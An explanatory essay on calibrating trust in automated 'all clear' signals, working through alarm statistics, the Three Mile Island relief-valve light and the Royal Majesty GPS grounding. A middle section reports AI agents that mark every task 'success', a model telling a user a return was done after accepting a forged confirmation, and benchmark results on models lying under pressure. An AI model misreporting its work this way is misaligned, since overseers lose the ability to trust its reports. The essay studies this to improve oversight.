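# Trust calibration in human oversight: when an "all clear" from an automated system can be relied on

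## What an "all clear" is worth and what it means to trust one

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches how often that system is right. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it matters wherever a person oversees equipment or software that works on its own. Aircraft, power grids and medical scanners are older examples. The newest are AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. In all these cases the supervisor seldom sees the work itself, because inspecting it takes time that the automation was often bought to save. The supervisor instead relies on a signal to decide whether to look further.

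An operator in a waterworks control room is responsible for a pump several kilometres away. An alarm sounds when a sensor detects a fault in the pump and otherwise stays silent. While it is silent, the operator can get on with other work or send an engineer to check the pump, which takes an hour and usually turns up nothing. The silence is an *all clear*, a signal that nothing needs attention. Green status lights, scans on which software marks nothing suspicious, and messages that a task is finished are also all clears. A *false all clear* is one that appears while something is wrong.

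### Trust, and what people do with it

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either a state of mind or the conduct that follows from it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on the subject, separates the two. It treats *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. An operator who expects the alarm to sound if the pump fails trusts the alarm. *Reliance* is acting as if all is well because the system signals no problem, as when the operator leaves the pump alone while the alarm is silent. *Compliance* is acting as if there is a problem because the system signals one, as when the operator sends out an engineer after the alarm sounds. The distinction between reliance and compliance goes back to *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer,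 2004).

Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an alarm completely and still have the pump inspected every morning because the rules require it. Another may think the alarm is worthless but leave the pump unchecked because there is nobody to send. The number of inspections is therefore only indirect evidence of what the operator believes about the alarm.

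Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how often the system is right, for this task and under these conditions. If the alarm misses one fault in ten, a calibrated operator expects it to miss about one in ten. *Overtrust* is trust above what the system's record warrants. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below what the record warrants. They cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. Overtrust tends to go with what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call "misuse", relying on automation too much, and undertrust with "disuse", neglecting it. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers choose an alarm's settings without considering how rare the dangerous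 event is.

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular case, so Lee and See also require trust to be specific. The waterworks alarm may detect leaks well and worn bearings badly, and an operator with one general opinion of the alarm will then be overconfident about bearings. The alarm may also work on most days but fail during a power cut. Adjusting trust to such changes from hour to hour is much harder than matching it to the long-run record, because the operator needs some way of learning that conditions have changed.

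*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, as when an operator believes a silent alarm even though three households have just phoned to report dry taps. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, for example by not visiting the pump or testing the alarm's wiring for two years. The two overlap, and some researchers treat them as one phenomenon, but a biased operator discounts contrary evidence they already have, while a complacent one fails to look for it.

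Each of these criticisms depends on how much trust the alarm warrants. Nobody can fairly call the operator complacent without knowing how often there is a problem when the alarm is silent, which can be calculated.

### Four outcomes and one formula

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) set out this arithmetic in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* for the simplest kind of alarm, which is either on or off. In any given hour there is a fault or there is none, and the alarm sounds or stays silent, so four outcomes are possible. Suppose the pump has a fault in 1 hour of every 1,000, independently of other hours, and the alarm catches 90% of faults and sounds falsely in 5% of fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours, a little more than eleven years, the expected counts are as follows.

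| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 90 (hits) | 4,995 (false alarms) | 5,085 |
| Alarm silent | 10 (misses, or false all clears) | 94,905 (correct silences) | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The *value of an all clear* is the probability that all is well, given that the system signals that it is. Engineers and doctors call this the negative predictive value. In the table, 94,905 of the 94,915 silent hours are free of faults, so the value is 99.99%.

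Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result without the table. Write *p* for the probability of a fault, *h* for the share of faults that the alarm catches and *f* for the share of fault-free hours in which it sounds. Silence goes together with a healthy pump in a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of all hours, and with a faulty one in a fraction *p*(1 − *h*). The value of silence is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

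value of an all clear = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*)]

With the numbers above this is 0.94905 / (0.94905 + 0.0001), which is again 99.99%.

In the top row of the table, by contrast, only 90 of the 5,085 hours in which the alarm sounds contain a fault, so an alarm is correct less than 2% of the time. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same effect in driving. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen. The waterworks operator can therefore be well calibrated while doubting nearly every alarm and believing nearly every silence from the same device. This is the reason for separating compliance from reliance. According to Meyer's analysis, as summarised in *On the Relation Between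 Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is.

How often an alarm's silence is correct depends in turn on how common faults are. This is easy to forget because people tend to judge the alarm, and the fault rate is a property of the pump. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of critical events across five groups of participants, and silence was correct 98% of the time in the first group and 41% in the last. Someone who learned to trust silence in the first group and then moved to the last would have been wrong more often than right. The same effect occurs in diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that as a disease becomes rarer, a negative result becomes more reliable and a positive one less reliable.

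### A working alarm and a dead one

Now suppose the wire to the alarm has broken. The alarm never sounds, so *h* and *f* are both zero. The formula reduces to 1 − *p*, which means silence is now right 99.9% of the time.

The alarm contributes nothing to that figure, however good it sounds, because the pump is healthy in 999 hours out of 1,000 whether or not anyone has installed an alarm. An all clear should therefore be judged against the probability that all is well before any signal arrives. Silence from the working alarm raises that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, so its silence is wrong only about once in 9,500 silent hours, compared with once in 1,000 for the dead alarm.

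Whether this matters depends on how much damage a fault would do. If an inspection always finds the fault, inspecting after an all clear is worthwhile when the probability that the all clear is false, multiplied by the loss the inspection would avert, exceeds the cost of the inspection. If an engineer's visit costs $100, it is worthwhile with a dead alarm for any fault that would do more than $100,000 of damage, and with a working alarm for any fault that would do more than about $950,000. For faults between those two sums, an operator who believes the alarm works will reasonably decide against a visit, which will be a mistake if the wire has broken.

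An operator could hardly learn whether an alarm works by noticing how often its silence turns out to be right. An operator who works 160 hours a month beside a dead alarm has an 85% chance of getting through the month without a fault. People's trust tends to grow over uneventful stretches like this, which are almost as common with a dead alarm as with a working one.

*If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* (Hanley, 1983) gives a statistical rule for how much an uneventful stretch proves, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* restates it for surgeons. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of a complication is at most 3 in *n*. By this rule, the operator would need more than 3,000 silent hours without a fault, or about nineteen months of work, just to be confident that silence has a lower error rate than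 the dead alarm's 1 in 1,000.

Even that assumes that the operator would have noticed a fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess drug trials, recommends asking two questions about any trial that found no side effects: how thoroughly did the researchers look for them, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? The first question is a problem for anyone who relies on an alarm, because relying on its silence means not looking for faults. If a worn bearing is slowly causing damage and the alarm stays silent, the operator will remember that month as another one without faults.

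In this example, a working alarm sounds falsely about eight times in 160 hours, so a whole month without a false alarm should make the operator suspect that the alarm is dead. This clue exists only because the alarm sounds falsely so often. A better model that still catches 90% of faults but sounds falsely in only 1 of 10,000 fault-free hours would sound about once in 1,000 hours in total, so the operator should expect a silent month even when it works. The fewer false alarms a system gives, the longer its failure can go unnoticed. This is why smoke detectors have a test button, which lets people check the alarm without waiting for it to sound.

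### "Task done" as a signal

When an AI agent reports that a task is done, its user is in the same position as the operator whose alarm is silent. A failed task corresponds to the fault, and a report of success corresponds to the silence. The same four outcomes and formula apply. The probability of a problem, *p*, is now the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong, or one minus its *task success rate*. The miss rate, 1 − *h*, is now the *false-success rate*, the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes.

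Filling in the table for an agent requires a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own report. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for 25 simulated robot tasks, such as grasping, stacking and handing over objects. The agent ends an attempt by issuing a "done" command, which records its judgement that the task is complete. A hidden program then examines the physical result and never shows the agent its verdict, so the researchers can compare the two judgements.

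An agent's report of success can be as uninformative as silence from the alarm with the broken wire. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied records from AppWorld, a test in which agents handle email, payments, shopping and similar tasks, and finish by writing either "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani excluded both from the analysis because their entries carried no information. A "success" report from such an agent is right exactly as often as the agent completes its task.

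The largest practical difference between the pump and the agent is the failure rate, *p*. The pump fails in one hour of 1,000. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the best combination of model and control software failed in 27% of attempts, and the nine combinations together failed in 73%. If agents reported on themselves as accurately as the waterworks alarm reports on the pump, they would admit 90% of their failures and wrongly report failure on 5% of their successes. Their "done" would then be right 96% of the time at a failure rate of 27%, but only 78% of the time at 73%. The same accuracy that makes the alarm's silence nearly certain to be right for a reliable pump leaves more than one "done" in five false for an agent on tasks that are too hard for it. People who trust agents the way they learned to trust dependable machinery will therefore overtrust them, even if the agents report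 no worse than the machinery did.

### Skill and truthfulness

The formula has separate terms for how often the agent fails and what it reports when it does, and neither determines the other. An agent that rarely fails could still report every failure as a success.

Researchers studying trust between people made a similar distinction long before there were agents to apply it to, and Lee and See list a series of examples. Hovland, Janis and Kelly (1953) based trust on a person's expertise and on whether the person has a motive to lie. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) distinguished ability from integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the trusting party accepts. The client of a good accountant who hides mistakes needs an outside audit, while the client of an honest accountant who makes many mistakes may only need to read the accountant's own notes.

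Asking about a machine's motive can mislead. A stuck status light has no motive, and an agent can give a false report because it accepted someone else's. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The experimenters arranged for the website to send back a forged confirmation. The model accepted it and told the user the task was finished without checking the order's status. For a supervisor's purposes, a report is truthful if it agrees with the facts, and an agent can give an untruthful one through carelessness as well as deceit.

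There is some evidence that more capable models are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. It first establishes what a language model believes about a matter of fact, then pressures the model to state the opposite. Accuracy is whether the belief is correct, and honesty is whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 means that the two orderings are identical. The models date from early 2025 or before, and lying under pressure is different from misreporting one's own finished work when nobody is pressing for a particular answer. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that models will report more truthfully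 as they become more skilled. A user who has watched an agent succeed many times has learned something about *p* but very little about *h*, because only the tasks an agent fails show whether it reports failure truthfully.

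## Three Mile Island, 1979: a light that showed the command, not the valve

An indicator on a machine, like an agent's report, is really tested only when something fails. Before dawn on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, opened and then stuck open. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes without their knowing.

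### The valve and its light

Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps drove water through the hot core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling, and then through steam generators, where its heat turned a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, absorbed changes in the volume of the reactor water. The relief valve sat on top of this tank. If the pressure rose too far, the control system opened the valve and let steam out through a drain pipe into another tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Once the pressure had fallen enough, the control system cut power to the valve, which was meant to close it. If the valve stayed open, the operators could shut a backup, the block valve, in the same line.

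At 4:00:36 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators began to stop. With nothing to carry its heat away, the reactor water expanded, and the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as before. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, the setting at which the valve should have closed, but it stayed open.

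The panel light was on when the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the relief valve, had power, and off when it did not. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The plant had added the light after the relief valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, but the light could not detect a stuck valve.

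The light could reveal a fault in the control system that left the current on. It could not reveal a jammed valve, because it went out when the current was cut off, whether or not the valve had closed. Such valves had stuck open nine times before at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers.

As with the dead alarm, everyday experience would not have revealed the problem, because a relief valve is shut nearly all the time. The operators needed the light to be right just after the valve had opened, because that is when a valve can stick open.

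### How the crew read the other instruments

The core could have survived the leak. Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. But the operators also saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. They had learned never to let the tank fill completely, which they called "going solid", because that makes the pressure harder to control and might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had led him to think the pumps were adding too much water.

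The pressurizer level gauge was accurate, but the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, and they had been trained to believe that enough water in the pressurizer meant a full core. That was untrue when the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the reactor water reached its boiling point, and steam forming in the core pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose further as the core lost water, giving the operators a second false all clear, and they drained more water out. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the reactor system's capacity, left through the relief valve and the drain the operators had opened.

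Falling pressure together with a rising level was evidence of a leak, but the crew had never seen that combination in the plant or on the training simulator. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, found it just as strange. Nobody had a good explanation, and the crew went on controlling the level.

The drain pipe's temperature should have been a more direct sign of the leak. Steam escaping through the relief valve heated the pipe, and under one emergency procedure a temperature of 200°F indicated an open valve. Another required operators to shut the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe normally ran hot because one of the valves above it leaked slightly. It had been well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had shut the block valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. During the accident he saw readings that he later recalled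 as about 230°F, and he attributed them to residual heat from the valve's brief opening. The recorded data reached 285°F.

By then a reading above 130°F no longer helped anyone tell an open valve from a closed one. A reading of 285°F could still have helped, but nobody had given the operators adequate information about how hot the pipe should be after the valve had opened. Zewe's explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less so with time, because the pipe would have cooled once steam stopped flowing through it.

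At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects water at the bottom of the containment building. Four minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst, and more water poured out. Frederick did not know where the water was coming from. He recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water out of the building, and the crew did so. As the temperature and pressure in the building rose, they turned on its coolers and fans. Shortly after 5:00 the main reactor pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and shut off all four over the next forty minutes, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

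Each response dealt with a symptom, and most were sensible on their own terms. But the signs together were much stronger evidence of an open valve than any one of them alone. Suppose that a relief valve of this kind sticks open once in every 50 openings. The unlit lamp does not change that, so the odds that the valve is open start at 1 to 49. Suppose also that a hot pipe is twice as likely with an open valve as with a closed one, and an unexplained flood in the sump twenty times as likely. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2 and then by 20, giving 40 to 49, or a 45% chance that the valve is open. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how operators can miss a large chance that the valve is open if they explain each sign separately, or leave it unexplained, and keep assuming that the valve is closed.

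The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators relied on the light and did not heed the other indications. That fits the definition of automation bias, although some of the evidence they discounted had been misleading for weeks.

Someone finally shut the block valve at 6:22, for reasons still in dispute. Leland Rogers, Babcock & Wilcox's representative at the site, recalled asking on a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether the valve was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested shutting it, but also that the crew shut it because they could think of nothing else to try. The first two accounts credit someone who had not been in the control room when the light went out.

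Closing the valve stopped the leak, and the pressure began to rise. By then the water had already fallen below the top of the core, and the crew did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, but the commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the reactor could be repaired.

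### True signals that the crew missed

Three emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water supply to the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the pumps were running, but no water was reaching the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two lines. The crew had confirmed that the pumps were running, but not that they were delivering water.

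Two lights on the panel correctly showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a routine test and may not have reopened them. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator, Craig Faust, found the valves closed and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion while the crew looked for the main problem.

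More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones or pick out the important ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but had not solved the problem. One shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the investigators. The sump alarm was among the most useful pieces of evidence available that morning, but nothing distinguished it from dozens of unimportant alarms.

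### The same valve at Davis-Besse and Beznau

A very similar accident had nearly happened eighteen months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor of nearly identical design. According to a minute-by-minute reconstruction by Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, the operators had no direct indication of the valve's position and assumed it had closed. Six minutes in, they turned off the emergency pumps because the pressurizer was filling up. At about ten minutes, the shift supervisor realised that water must be boiling in the core, which the training had implied could not happen while the pressurizer level was high. At 23 minutes, the supervisor learned that pressure in the containment building was rising, saw that only a large leak could cause this, guessed where it was, and ordered the block valve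 shut.

The crew at Three Mile Island had similar evidence from their own containment building within about twenty minutes, and turned on the fans. The supervisor at Davis-Besse had by then stopped believing that a high water level guaranteed a full core, which may be why the evidence from the building made sense to him. Davis-Besse also had more room for error because it was running at only 9% of full power, so it had far less heat to remove.

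The Kemeny Commission found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written, more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another power company had raised related concerns. None of these warnings led to new instructions for other plants.

Operators at Beznau, in Switzerland, had dealt with the same kind of failure much faster. Ross (1979), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, sent American plants a report by Westinghouse, another reactor manufacturer, on an incident at Beznau in August 1974. One of two relief valves had broken and stayed open, and an operator shut it off two to three minutes after the reactor stopped. According to a reader's comment under Devanney's article, which cites the NRC's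 inquiry into Three Mile Island, the Beznau control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position, so the operators could see whether the valve was open.

The time was two or three minutes at Beznau, which had a position indicator, about twenty at Davis-Besse, which had none, and 142 at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread a light. These were three incidents at different plants rather than a controlled comparison, and the Beznau time rests on a spoken report.

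The Westinghouse engineers also judged that Beznau could run safely with one relief valve shut off, since other valves would protect it from excess pressure. If the same was true at Three Mile Island, shutting the block valve on mere suspicion would have been a low-risk test.

### Operators, training or the panel

Investigators agree that the operators did the wrong things but disagree about why. The Kemeny Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, and listed poor training, unclear procedures, bad control room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing causes.

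Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, blamed the errors on equipment, the presentation of information, procedures and training, not on deficiencies in the operators. They built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The training programme met every government standard, yet operators spent only 5% of their training time on simulators, the best place to practise diagnosing plant problems.

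Derivan (2014), in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, argues that training was the root cause. Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, where the crew also turned off the emergency pumps. Candidates failed the manufacturer's examination if they let the reactor system fill up, and the manufacturer did not understand that a leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the level rise while the pressure falls. About a dozen operators at the two plants made the same decision to turn off the pumps. Derivan has an obvious interest in blaming the training, but individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation for so many identical choices. Derivan also suspects that the investigators spared the manufacturer because a lawsuit was coming, but this is conjecture.

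Training explains the decision about the pumps better than the delay over the valve. Derivan's crew had learned the same rules and still found the leak in about twenty minutes. The light, a drain pipe that always ran hot, the large number of alarms, and a crew that did not reconsider its first conclusion also contributed to the much longer delay at Three Mile Island. Both mistakes were necessary for the disaster. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, and closing the block valve early would have stopped the loss of water.

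### Showing the result

After the accident, the NRC ordered every licensed plant and every applicant for an operating licence to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC's *Task II.D*, a record of the measures it took on these valves, lists this as item II.D.3. The agency clarified the item in NUREG-0737 (November 1980) and issued requirements. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the corresponding paragraph of its regulations under the title "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

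A sound sensor can show directly whether a valve is open, because it responds to the escaping steam. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers fitted such sensors to six types of relief and safety valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. They also measured the background noise in working plants. The signal was 100 to 1,000 times stronger with a valve open than with it shut. At Three Mile Island, such a sensor would have kept registering the leak after the solenoid lost power.

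A signal that an order was sent to a machine does not show that the machine carried it out. After an order to close a valve, the control system has to cut the power, the mechanism has to move, the flow has to stop and the pressure has to recover. A signal from one of these steps is evidence that the process got that far, but little evidence that it went further. The unlit lamp was good evidence that the power was off, but not that the valve had closed. Similarly, the running feedwater pumps were good evidence that the pumps had started, and an AI agent's record of an edit is good evidence that the agent changed a program, whether or not the change fixed anything.

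The command is usually the easiest thing to display because the control system already has it. Showing the result requires a sensor on the equipment itself, which someone has to buy and maintain.

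## The Royal Majesty, 1995: a display that hid the loss of satellite navigation

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. The sea was calm, visibility was at least 10 miles, and all the navigation equipment worked except for one cable. The main displays on the bridge all took their information from one faulty source, so they agreed with each other, whereas at Three Mile Island several instruments contradicted the misleading light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

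### Thirty-three hours without satellites

The ship left Bermuda for Boston, 677 nautical miles away, at about noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition, which was probably correct. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver that was normally accurate to within 100 metres.

Fifty-two minutes after departure, the cable between the receiver and its antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then failed for good at 1:11 p.m. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, but the investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose. They worked out the time of the failure from an automatic log, which kept recording courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°.

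Raytheon designed the receiver in the 1980s, before satellite coverage was complete, and built it to switch to dead reckoning when it had no satellite signal. Dead reckoning estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's course and speed, so the receiver's estimates left out the sideways push of wind and current. The wind blew from the east-northeast for most of the voyage, and the NTSB calculated that it could have produced a current carrying the ship about 8 miles a day to the west-southwest. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's high sides. Over 33 hours, the ship drifted off its route at an average of half a mile an hour.

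The receiver signalled the change to dead reckoning in four ways. It chirped for a second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. It displayed SOL, for a problem with the satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, and it closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the receiver was on a chart table behind the main console, where nobody heard the chirp. The officers did not notice the letters, the autopilot's software did not check whether positions were marked invalid, and the installer had not connected an external alarm.

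The last failure arose because two companies made different assumptions. Raytheon expected any device that used its receiver's positions to check whether they were marked valid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, and to send blanks or nothing when it had none. The industry standard for these messages had no agreed way to indicate that a receiver had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the validity mark, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that defined it.

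### Why the 200-metre check could not fail

The autopilot had a safeguard against bad positions. It estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning, using the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the speed log, and compared this estimate with the GPS position. If the two were within 200 metres of each other, the limit set for this voyage, the autopilot accepted the GPS position, corrected its course and began its next estimate from that position. If they were further apart, a loud alarm sounded.

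This was a real test while the receiver had satellite signals. A working receiver gave the ship's true position, which differed from the autopilot's estimate by the drift since the last accepted position, and a sudden error in the satellite position would show up as a large difference. Once the cable had come loose, the receiver calculated its position from the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot. Both positions then left out the drift, so the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

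A second alarm was meant to sound if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from its route. It measured the distance between the route and the GPS position, which the autopilot was steering to keep on the route. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The master could compare the chart with the map on the radar screen, but the two would have matched wherever the ship was.

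An *independent check* uses neither the system's report nor the data behind it. The Loran-C receiver beside the GPS receiver could have provided one. Loran-C, an older system, calculated positions from the timing of radio signals from stations on land, and it did not use the GPS antenna, the gyrocompass or the speed log. After the grounding it showed the ship's true position, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier.

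The navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and to within about 500 metres near the American coast. At the average rate of drift, the gap between them would have exceeded a mile within four hours of the cable's failure, even if their original disagreement had partly hidden the drift. Comparing the two positions then would have given the crew more than a day to correct the course. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare them. The officers regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, but it was useful for that only if they could tell that GPS had failed.

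The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to believe, because Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, an account by a former ship's officer, puts the ship about 14 miles southwest of its route by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) are more sympathetic in *On Your Watch*, noting that it is hard to judge the distance between two positions from digits without plotting them. But an error of 14 miles would have changed the longitude by roughly a quarter of a degree, which should have been visible in the digits.

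Suppose, for illustration, that the displayed position is badly wrong on 1 voyage in 100. A check that uses the same data will agree with the display whether the display is right or wrong, so after ten such checks the chance of a serious error is still 1 in 100. If an independent check detects 90% of serious errors, raises no false alarms and agrees with the display, the chance of a serious error falls to about 1 in 1,000. If a second check, independent of the first and equally reliable, also agrees, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The master's chart, map and position display all agreed, but they counted as only one piece of evidence because they relied on the same position data.

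### An alarm that had worked before

The officers had reason to trust the position alarm because they had heard it work. Before February 1995, the ship's superstructure or tall buildings in port had sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. The calculated position then became erratic, the map jumped about on the radar screen, and the alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping", and it generally lasted a few minutes. They had learned by trial and error that they could keep the map usable by switching the autopilot to a different mode before acknowledging the alarm.

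This experience taught the officers that a bad GPS position came with a jumping map and a loud alarm. That was true of chopping, but when dead reckoning carried the position smoothly forward from the last good one, the map did not jump and the alarm did not sound. The alarm had not failed completely, unlike the alarm system before the North American blackout of August 2003, and a test with a deliberately false position would have set it off. The officers were right to trust it to detect chopping but wrong to trust it to detect a switch to dead reckoning, which is what Lee and See mean by trust that is not specific enough.

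The company moved the antenna in February to reduce chopping, and complaints fell. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that this fix made a new problem possible, because the crew's trust grew during four months with few interruptions and their method of spotting bad data no longer covered most of the ways GPS could fail. The NTSB likewise suggested that years of reliable GPS might have led the officers to believe they no longer needed a second source.

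Still, the letters SOL and DR were on the receiver's screen the whole time. If the officers read off the position every hour, they looked at that screen more than thirty times, and all of them knew what the letters meant. Lützhöft and Dekker put the letters at about one-sixth of the size of the position figures, and those figures looked the same whether they came from satellites or from dead reckoning. In their view, the officers looked to the receiver for a position and found one. The NTSB added that the letters had also appeared during chopping, so the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. It also blamed the alarm, citing what Wiener and Curry had called "primary/backup inversion", because the crew waited for the alarm, which was the backup, when the letters were the primary indication of trouble.

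STN Atlas had warned in its manual that if the system worked faultlessly, the navigator might lose interest in overseeing it.

### Two buoys

Ships approaching Boston follow traffic lanes that keep them clear of the shallow water around Nantucket. A line of buoys marks the lanes, beginning with one called BA. By finding BA, the crew could check the GPS position against something outside the ship, and the master asked about the buoy three times.

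At about 6:45 p.m. on 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target about 7 miles away. It appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the BA buoy, exactly where the radar map showed it. The target passed 1.5 miles to the left of the ship at about 7:20, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was. When the master telephoned ten minutes later, the chief officer said that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to confirm this by eye, and the master did not ask.

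The target was probably a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The wind had been pushing the ship in almost the same direction, and by that evening the ship had also drifted about 15 miles. If it had drifted a few miles more or less, the radar would probably have shown nothing at BA's expected position.

Unlike the chart and the map, the radar echo was independent of the GPS, and it misled the chief officer by coincidence. An echo shows that something is there but does not identify it. The buoys' lights could have identified it, because BA's yellow light flashed four times every 20 seconds and AR's flashed every 2.5 seconds. The chief officer later explained that he had not been concerned about confirming the buoy's identity because the GPS and the map showed that this was unnecessary. He was relying on the position he should have been checking to decide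 how carefully to check it.

The second officer took over at 8:00. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. The chief officer did not tell him about the circumstances in which he had identified BA. The second officer did not see the next buoy, BB, by eye or on radar, although he had seen the buoys both ways on earlier trips. When the master telephoned at about 9:45 to ask whether he had seen BB, the second officer said yes. He gave the same answer when the master came to the bridge at about 10:00 and asked again.

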